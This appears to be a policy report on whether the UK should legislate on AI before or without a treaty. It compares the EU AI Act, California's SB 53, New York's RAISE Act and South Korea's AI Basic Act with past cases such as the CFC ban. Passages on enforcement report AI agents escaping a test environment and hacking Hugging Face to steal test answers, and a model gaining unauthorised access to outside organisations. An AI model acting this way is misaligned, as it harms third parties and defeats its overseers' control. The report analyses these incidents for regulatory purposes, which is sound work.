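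People in the UK therefore got most of the new protections before the treaty bound the country. The steps that ministers had left until last took the longest. In 2017 Parliament passed a private member's bill from the Scottish National Party MP Eilidh Whiteford that required ministers to report on their progress toward ratification but set no deadline. Ratification took another five years, partly because the domestic abuse bill lapsed at the 2019 general election.

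Because of this delay, British prosecutors could not bring some cases over abuse committed abroad until 2021, and the convention's independent experts had no mandate to examine the UK's record until it ratified. Even then, the UK entered a reservation to Article 59, on residence permits for migrant victims.

The UK brought its law into line with the Istanbul Convention before ratifying it, which did not help the treaty take effect. The treaty needed ten ratifications, including eight from Council of Europe members, and reached that number without the UK. A state that takes this approach relies on others to bring the treaty into force.

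### Human cloning: a national ban and no treaty

Britain passed a law against human reproductive cloning, but no global treaty followed. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that Britain's 1990 fertility law did not cover embryos made by cell nuclear replacement, the technique that had produced Dolly the sheep. This meant no statute stopped a clinic from trying to produce a cloned baby. Ministers rushed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act through Parliament, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. Under the Act, anyone who placed in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation could go to prison for up to ten years.

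Eight days later, at the request of France and Germany, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider a convention against reproductive cloning. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. Countries including the United States and Costa Rica wanted to ban both, while Britain and Belgium wanted a treaty that covered only reproduction. In March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and Britain voted against.

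The British Act probably made no difference to these talks. The talks failed because countries disagreed about research, which the Act left lawful. The Act banned only what almost everyone opposed, so it gave neither side a reason to compromise.

If Britain had waited for the UN, it would have had to rely on its courts, which would have been enough. The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's ruling in January 2002 and the House of Lords upheld that decision in 2003, so the gap in the 1990 law lasted only about two months. Ministers could not have known this would happen in November 2001, and the ban imposed little burden because no reputable clinic wanted to clone a baby. It was also easy to revise, and Parliament moved it into the main fertility statute in 2008.

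The UN talks show a risk of waiting for a broad AI treaty. Governments agreed that the worst use of a technology should be banned, but they failed to ban it by treaty because they tied it to another use they disagreed about. A single country can legislate on the part that is not in dispute.

### CFCs: a national ban before a global one

Those three British laws could largely succeed without action by other countries. Protecting the ozone layer required international action, because chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in sprays, refrigerators and foams, do the same damage wherever people release them.

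Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. In March 1978 three American agencies banned them as propellants in all but essential aerosols. Manufacturers had until October to stop making the gases for most sprays and until December to stop making the sprays, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Aerosols had accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and the ban cut the amount in aerosols by about 95%, according to the Federal Register (1993). The United States therefore gave up nearly half its CFC consumption without a treaty. This was fairly easy because pumps and other propellants were cheap.

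Other uses were harder to regulate. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected to decide the next year whether to control CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. But EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) lists nothing between the aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. In August 1988 the agency issued its rules to carry out the Protocol. By the mid-1980s world CFC production had returned to roughly its level before the aerosol bans. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so emissions from those years kept destroying ozone long afterwards.

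The aerosol ban had mixed effects on the negotiations. In the early 1980s the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, most of which had already restricted aerosols, proposed that other countries do the same. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which it already had. Each side wanted a treaty that would require few changes at home, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no limits on CFCs.

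In 1987 the United States and 22 other countries agreed to cut certain CFCs to half of their 1986 levels by 1998. Because the baseline was 1986, the United States got no credit for the CFC sprays it had given up in 1978. Countries that still used CFCs in sprays could begin with the easiest cuts, while American industry had to start on harder ones.

The economist Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, attributes the 1987 breakthrough to the rapid development of cheap substitutes in the United States. Producers could gain from a ban on CFCs, so they stopped opposing one. The aerosol ban was only partly responsible for this, because the new deodorant propellants did not replace the CFCs used in refrigerators. But it showed that a large economy could give up a major use of CFCs at little cost.

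### When acting alone pays

A simple example shows why a country might legislate alone in some cases and insist on a treaty in others. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to adopt a rule. Each time a country adopts it, that country loses 3 and both countries gain 2. If only one adopts it, that country ends up 1 worse off and the other 2 better off. If both adopt it, each loses 3 and gains 4, so each ends up 1 better off.

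Now suppose the rule benefits the country that adopts it by 4 and still benefits the other country by 2. A country that acts alone then gains 1. The table shows one country's result in each situation.

| Who adopts the rule | Home benefit of 2 | Home benefit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 | 0 |
| This country only | −1 | 1 |
| The other country only | 2 | 2 |
| Both countries | 1 | 3 |

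With a home benefit of 2, each country does better by not adopting the rule, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it unless they can make a binding agreement. With a home benefit of 4, each does better by adopting it, whatever the other does, so no treaty is necessary. If the figures are yearly, a country that waits for a treaty in this second case while the other also does nothing loses 1 for every year of delay.

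### How going first can hurt the talks

With the same figures, acting early can spoil an agreement. If the home benefit is 2, one country could offer to adopt the rule on condition that the other does too. The other would accept, because it would gain 1 instead of nothing. But if the first country has already adopted the rule and cannot go back, the second is already getting 2 and would get only 1 by joining, so it stays out. The first country loses 1 and the second gains 2, for a combined gain of 1, when a treaty would have given them a combined gain of 2.

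In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) analysed this problem for pollution, where countries choose how much to cut, not just whether to act. Each country cuts emissions until cutting another tonne would cost more than it benefits its own people. When one country cuts more than this, the air gets cleaner, so other countries gain less from cutting another tonne and cut less.

*Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation* (Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues) gives a formula for how much a follower offsets a leader's emissions cuts. For each extra tonne the leader cuts, the follower cuts b/(b + c) of a tonne less, where b is how fast the benefit of further cuts declines and c is how fast the follower's costs rise. If b and c are equal, total emissions fall by only half a tonne for each extra tonne the leader pays to cut.

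Negotiations can make things worse, because what a country will accept in a deal depends on what it would get without one. If one country has already committed to large emissions cuts, the others lose less if talks fail, so they can hold out for a deal that requires less of them. In Hoel's model, as Brandt summarises it, total emissions could even end up higher than if the first country had made no early commitment.

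Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, reached a similar conclusion for talks in which countries do not know each other's costs. If a country commits to large emissions cuts beforehand, there is less to gain from a deal, so the countries are more likely to miss an efficient one.

### How going first can help

The country in Hoel's model sets a good example, but the others learn nothing from it that would change their minds. Brandt's model, published in *Resource and Energy Economics* in 2004, adds uncertainty about costs. Governments do not know how expensive cuts will be, but they know the cost will be much the same for all of them. One country pays to find out and learns that cuts are cheap. It would like to tell the others, but they cannot check its claim, and they know it would say the same if cuts were expensive.

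Suppose the rule in the earlier example, which benefits both countries by 2 each time one of them adopts it, costs either 1 or 3 to adopt, and the cost is the same for both. The second country thinks 3 is much more likely, so it does nothing. The first country discovers that the cost is 1. Adopting the rule would not prove this, because a country facing a cost of 3 could gain by bluffing. If the other country followed, the bluffer would get 4 at a cost of 3.

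The first country therefore has to do something that would leave a bluffer worse off. Suppose it adopts a version of the rule that is twice as strict, which costs 2 if the rule is cheap and 6 if it is expensive, with no extra benefit. A bluffer would lose 2 even if the other country followed. A country with low costs gains 2 if the other follows, compared with 1 if it adopts the ordinary rule and is not believed. The second country can work this out, so it concludes that the rule is cheap and adopts the ordinary version.

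This argument depends on countries having similar costs. Brandt also considers the case where their costs are unrelated. Other countries then leave more of the work to a country with low costs, so each country has a reason to make cuts look expensive for it. If costs are partly related, going first benefits a country only if the link is strong enough.

In a more political version of Brandt's argument, industry groups lobby against regulation by warning that it will cost too much, and governments find this hard to dispute while nobody has tried it. Once one country has a law in force, other governments can see what it costs, and the warnings become less convincing if the cost is low. Brandt (2013) reaches a similar result about damage, that a country acting at its own expense can convince others that a problem is worse than they thought.

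Brandt compares a risk of going first to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The country that goes first tends to be the one that expects the strongest response from others, and so the one most likely to have overestimated that response. British ministers who expect a domestic AI law to inspire other governments should probably lower their forecasts of that effect.

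Schwerhoff and colleagues count three ways in which one country's climate action can lead others to do less and six in which it can lead them to do more. They suggest that the positive effects may well be larger, but this is a judgement, because they had no data to add up the effects. They say a leader has most influence if it is good at producing new knowledge, other governments trust it, and its economy resembles those of the biggest polluters.

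Hoel returned to the subject nearly three decades later in *Global impact of national climate policy in the Nordic countries* (Greaker, Golombek and Hoel, 2018). The paper concludes that small countries have the best chance of influencing others by developing technology that others can use. It also discusses a moral argument for acting early, that a country should do what an ideal treaty would require of it even if no other country follows.

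### How far AI rules fit

Rules about how organisations use AI on people mostly resemble the case with a home benefit of 4. If Parliament gave people a right to know that AI had contributed to a decision about their welfare benefits, nearly all the gains would go to people in the UK, as with the right to see computer records in 1984. The right would work even if other countries did not do the same. The Framework Convention covers this kind of rule, so waiting for other countries to ratify it makes little sense on these grounds. The rule could still be a bad one if it cost more than it was worth, but a treaty would not fix that.

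Rules on frontier models are harder to classify. If a British regulator made a developer fix a dangerous flaw before release, people everywhere would benefit, because companies usually sell much the same model around the world. Britain might bear a large share of the drawbacks, such as later access to new models or lost investment, and would remain exposed to models that other governments had not checked. This looks more like the case with a home benefit of 2. But a successful attack using AI could do so much damage in Britain that even a modest reduction in the risk would justify a national law. Nobody has reliable figures for the benefits or the drawbacks, and much of the disagreement about a UK frontier law reflects different guesses about them.

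Brandt's argument applies to only some of the costs of frontier rules. The same few companies would have to comply in every country, and a developer that had built a testing process for one regulator could reuse much of it for the next. A British law could therefore give other governments useful evidence about the cost of compliance. It would provide much less evidence about the harm of losing ground to a rival, which is what worries the American and Chinese governments. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so Britain is not very similar to the countries it would most like to persuade. But it does have AISI's expertise, and if Greaker and colleagues' conclusion carries over to AI, good tests that other governments can adopt may influence them more than the law requiring those tests.

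The pollution models fit AI badly in two ways. First, emissions add up, so a cut by one country helps whatever the others do, but the danger from AI may depend on a single model. In that case, rules in nine countries could achieve little if the model's developer was based in the tenth, while one rule that covered that developer could achieve a great deal. Second, a country can set conditions on a foreign AI model sold to its residents, although it cannot regulate the smoke from a foreign factory. The effect of those conditions depends on whether the company would rather comply or leave the market.

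Hoel's warning applies most clearly to an unconditional commitment on something Britain could otherwise trade in negotiations. An Act need not make such a commitment. Parliament could put frontier AI duties into law but let ministers bring them into force only once certain other countries had adopted similar ones, which would make the Act an offer to those countries. People in Britain would get no protection from the duties until then, so this makes sense only for rules that would do little good if Britain adopted them alone.

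A country that puts its rules into force early should consider how a later agreement will measure progress. If the Manchester Compact set each government's target as an improvement on the rules it had in 2027, Britain would get no more credit for an existing law than the United States got for its aerosol ban. An agreement that set the same minimum duties for every country would avoid this problem.

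## The European Union's AI Act, passed before the convention was ratified

The European Union changed its own law before ratifying the Framework Convention, which is the order British governments normally prefer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). That was two months before the Council of Europe adopted the convention's text.

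The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have applied in stages since February 2025. On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament consented to ratifying the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the convention as a global baseline and the Act as a higher standard within the EU. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May.

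### How the Act carries out the convention

The EU did not pass a new law to ratify the convention. In a declaration to the Council of Europe, it committed to using the AI Act to apply the convention's main duties to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It added that other EU laws might contribute. The draft decision on ratification, as published by EU Monitor, was firmer and said the EU would implement the convention "exclusively" through the Act and other relevant EU law.

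The Act covers much of what the convention requires. It sets rules for how companies manage many of the risks to human rights, and it bans some uses of AI. The EU can also rely on its data protection law for remedies, as that law already limits fully automated decisions.

Under Article 27 of the convention, EU members apply EU rules in their dealings with each other, provided this does not undermine the convention's purpose or its application to other parties. If France thought Germany was failing to police an AI tool for assessing benefit claims, it would rely on the AI Act and the EU's courts. A dispute between the UK and the EU would fall under the convention if both were bound by it.

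By legislating first, the EU may have made the convention slower to take effect. Once the EU has common rules on a subject, its members generally cannot make their own treaties that would affect those rules, which probably explains why none of the 27 has signed the convention individually. The EU's ratification will bind them all once the convention takes effect, but the three ratifications still needed from Council of Europe members will have to come from the 19 that are outside the EU.

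The EU also ratified the convention at an awkward time. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI. Eight days later, the EU ratified the human rights convention it had promised to carry out through the same Act. The delay does not breach the convention, which is not yet in force. But if the convention takes effect before December 2027, the EU will have to rely on older laws for much of what it promised.

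### What the Act requires, and from when

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. Most other uses, such as spam filters, face few or no new duties.

High-risk uses fall between these. In some, AI performs a safety function in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. Others involve sensitive decisions about people, for example in hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and border control. The company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it and, before selling it, assess whether it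 complies with the Act. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must assign competent staff to oversee it. Public bodies and some companies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whatever people use them for. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, though the Act exempts some open-source models from part of this. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a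 model is among the most advanced if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table combines the original timetable with the changes set out in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

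| Part of the Act | Original start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | In application |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In application; models already on sale by then have until August 2027 |
| Commission's power to enforce the rules on those models | 2 August 2026 | In application |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | In application |
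| Machine-readable marks on AI content | 2 August 2026 | In application; older systems had until 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Added in 2026 | In application since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk decisions about people | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

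The postponement may last much longer for some systems. If a company sells the first copy of a CV-sifting tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Companies therefore have some reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid significant changes to them. Older systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

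### Enforcement so far

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The UK's AI Security Institute lacks these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

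Two incidents that summer gave the Office its first difficult cases. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). A body that depended on cooperation could only have accepted the documents or kept asking.

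Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market. The Commission can reply that both companies already sell advanced models, and that a failure to contain a model during testing is evidence about how they manage risk. That argument seems enough to justify questioning the companies, but a fine for the escape itself would be harder to defend. The Framework Convention has a similar exemption, so ratifying it would not close this gap.

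The Commission was still gathering information in late November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Campaigners and researchers were urging EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also warned that the Act's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, which the EU has little capacity to check.

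Staffing limits how much the Office can do. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

### Whether the Act has influenced others

Supporters of legislating early say it lets a government shape both the later treaty and the behaviour of foreign companies. The evidence that the Act shaped the treaty is weak, because it protected the EU's freedom to regulate more than it changed what other governments agreed to do. The EU got a convention it could ratify without changing its law, and a clause that preserves its own rules among its members. But the other governments did not adopt the Act's most distinctive parts, such as its list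 of bans and its rules for general-purpose models.

The Act has not yet led to a wider agreement. The EU has so far failed to persuade Donald Trump to support global AI rules, according to Uuk's newsletter, which cites the Financial Times. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its efforts through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. It is enforcing the Act while it negotiates.

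The evidence on companies is better. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules on general-purpose models. Soares reports that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta signed none of it. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show that it does in some other way. Many of these companies had made voluntary safety promises before the Act applied to them, so their signatures do not prove that the law changed what they do.

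A dispute in spring 2026 helps show what legal powers add. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with strong cyber capabilities. Talks with Anthropic about its model Mythos went more slowly, and the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Until then, the EU was in much the same position as Britain, but with a date set for that to change.

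Enforcement against American companies also carries a political risk. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Britain has a smaller market and would probably find such threats harder to resist.

### Whether the EU legislated too early

Critics can point out that the EU wrote a detailed law for a technology that was changing quickly, then had to postpone much of it. The Commission's 2021 proposal came before ChatGPT and had no dedicated duties for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during negotiations. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay that September, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline,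 spurs standard setters*. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November.

Negotiators failed to agree in April 2026 and reached a deal only in May, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) recounts. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. Companies had spent months preparing for a deadline that might move, and those that were ready on time gained little from it.

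The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had little to do with new technology. Standards matter because the Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and companies rely on the standards to know how to meet them. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. A treaty would not have solved either problem, because somebody would still have had to write the standards and set up the regulators.

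The amendment is also evidence that early laws can be fixed. It took about eight months from proposal to publication, while changing a treaty among dozens of governments would usually take far longer. Legislators also used it to add a ban on "nudification" apps after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok. The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which apply to far fewer companies and had a code of practice ready before enforcement began.

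The EU made a mistake by fixing a start date for the high-risk duties before it knew that the standards would be ready. The UK Parliament could avoid this by letting ministers bring each part of an Act into force once the regulator and guidance are in place. Ministers might then never do so, but a final deadline in the Act would limit that risk.

### Costs and delayed launches

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody has measured what they cost in practice, and the main figures are forecasts. For the 2021 proposal, the Commission drew on a study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The study estimated how many hours each task would take and multiplied them by typical wages. From this, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. The total is between 5%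 and 9% of the system's value.

A company without a quality management system (internal procedures for keeping its products up to standard) would pay much more. The same study estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. A large company can spread this cost over many products, but a start-up with one product cannot. The Act has lighter requirements for small firms, and the Omnibus extended several of these to companies with up to 749 employees, within financial limits that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out.

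The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the study's figures to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied that this estimate used the highest cost, for companies not already doing any of the required work, and applied it far too widely. That objection is convincing, since the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. But the Commission's own forecast looks low. The Omnibus acknowledges a burden "heavier than expected", although it gives no figure.

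Evidence on delayed products comes mostly from companies' announcements, and the best-known cases involve laws other than the AI Act. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, four months after it opened in the United States and Britain, following questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024, Meta withheld a model that could interpret images from the EU because of uncertainty about data protection. Apple blamed EU competition law when it held back its AI features, which reached American iPhones in October 2024 and EU ones the next spring. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, but EU customers had to wait until the end of February, as did customers in the UK, which had no AI Act.

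The best statistical evidence is about data protection. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that the EU's data protection regulation caused about a third of apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. The regulation covered almost every app that handled personal data, so this result is weak evidence of how a handful of AI developers will respond to rules on advanced models. It is more relevant to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which will affect many small companies.

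### What the Act already requires of UK firms

The Act can apply to British companies even though the UK has left the EU. It covers any provider, anywhere in the world, that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. A Manchester firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for a client in Germany is therefore covered, even if it runs the software in Manchester. A British bank that uses AI only to assess customers in Britain is normally not covered.

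Some of the Act's duties already apply to British companies. One that offers a customer service chatbot in France must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If its product generates images or text, the company must mark them so that software can detect that they were made by AI. It must not sell any system that the EU has banned. A British developer of general-purpose models must meet the same duties as an American one and, unless an open-source exemption applies, appoint a representative in the EU. Most British firms build on other companies' models and will not count as model developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model normally counts as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

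The larger burden will come in December 2027. A London company that sells a new CV-sifting tool to employers in Dublin will have to document and test it, register it in an EU database and appoint an EU representative. The company can usually assess its own compliance. Some products containing AI, such as many medical devices, need a certificate from an independent body. British bodies cannot issue one for the EU market unless the UK and the EU agree to recognise each other's checks.

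A UK AI Bill would add little work for these exporters if its duties were similar to the EU Act's, but they might have to pay for compliance twice if the duties differed. Firms that sell only in Britain would bear the full cost in either case. The Joint Committee on Human Rights used the EU Act as a starting point for its own proposals, which would make similar duties more likely.

People in Britain may benefit from the Act without a British law, because a developer that makes a model safer for the EU will often sell the same version in the UK. But people in Britain have no right to that version, and British ministers have no vote on the rules. The Act also doesn't require the AI Office to share the documents it obtains from developers with AISI.

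## AI laws in California, New York and South Korea without a treaty

California, New York and South Korea are closer comparisons for the UK than the EU is. The EU's AI Act covers 27 countries, so it cannot show how well one government does on its own. California's economy is slightly larger than Britain's, and South Korea, like Britain, gets most of its frontier models from American companies.

### California's SB 53

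California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made leading developers undergo yearly outside audits and keep a "kill switch" for their models. OpenAI opposed it, eight of the state's members of Congress called the risks "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to Mission Local. Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

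The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model is among the most advanced. Any company that trains such a model has some duties, but most fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The framework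 must cover certain topics, such as outside assessment and protection against theft, but the company chooses its own safeguards and decides what level of danger triggers them.

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

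Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks can report serious dangers or breaches of the Act to the state attorney general, and their employer must not punish them for it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late amendments narrowed this protection. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

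Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. No official can block a model's release.

### How New York matched its law to California's

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with much higher fines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

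The changes gave New York the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of what the legislature had passed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that complies in California will therefore have done much of what New York requires. But New York matched California by weakening its own law, and any government that copies an earlier law risks doing the same.

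New York kept some stricter rules, including a requirement that developers report incidents within 72 hours. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must disclose its owners to the Department of Financial Services before developing or deploying a frontier model in the state, and must help pay for the department's work. A new office in that department can write detailed rules, so New York can fill some gaps without a new statute. California's emergency office has no comparable general power.

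Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among American states that developers should have to publish safety frameworks, and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The states reached this consensus by copying each other, without a treaty or a federal law.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It is broader than the American laws. Many of its articles promote the AI industry, and the rest regulate everyday uses of AI and the most powerful models.

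Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI, and must label what it produces. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, for uses such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, must manage its risks, explain its results as far as they can, and keep a person in charge of it. Businesses that only use AI as a tool are mostly exempt, so a film studio doesn't have to label special effects that it made with someone else's software.

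The Act's safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and meet further criteria for how advanced and risky they are. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor incidents and report what they have done to the science ministry. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model anywhere yet met all the criteria.

The Act covers conduct abroad that affects South Korea's market or users. A foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative, whom the ministry can hold responsible, if it passes any of three thresholds: total yearly revenue of 1 trillion won (about £500 million), yearly revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million South Korean users a day.

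The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order, fails to appoint a representative or does not tell users that it uses AI faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about £15,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate during that period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths. Shortly before the Act took effect, 98% of AI start-ups surveyed by the Startup Alliance, a South Korean industry group, had no proper plan for complying.

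| | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| Training threshold | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | At least 10<sup>26</sup>, plus other tests |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None in the Act |
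| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won |

### The hack nobody had to report

By December 2026, only California had applied its frontier AI rules to a serious incident. That summer, OpenAI's agents got online through an unknown flaw in their closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test of their cyberattack abilities. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

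*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents may have met some of these conditions, but it is hard to prove that software intended to deceive anyone, and the damage was limited. A company would have no duty to report until it knew much of what an investigation is supposed to find out. New York and Illinois copied the definition word for word, so their laws have the same gap.

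California's emergency office replied that the Act was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this restraint more broadly, arguing that SB 53 leaves room for experiment because it is based on "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That is a fair reason for not requiring the state's approval before a release, but a poor one for exempting this hack, which demonstrated a risk that critics of SB 1047 had called hypothetical. A short report would also have been little work for OpenAI.

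In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Enforcement so far

Nobody outside the state government can tell how well developers are complying, because incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office does not have to start publishing yearly anonymised figures until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

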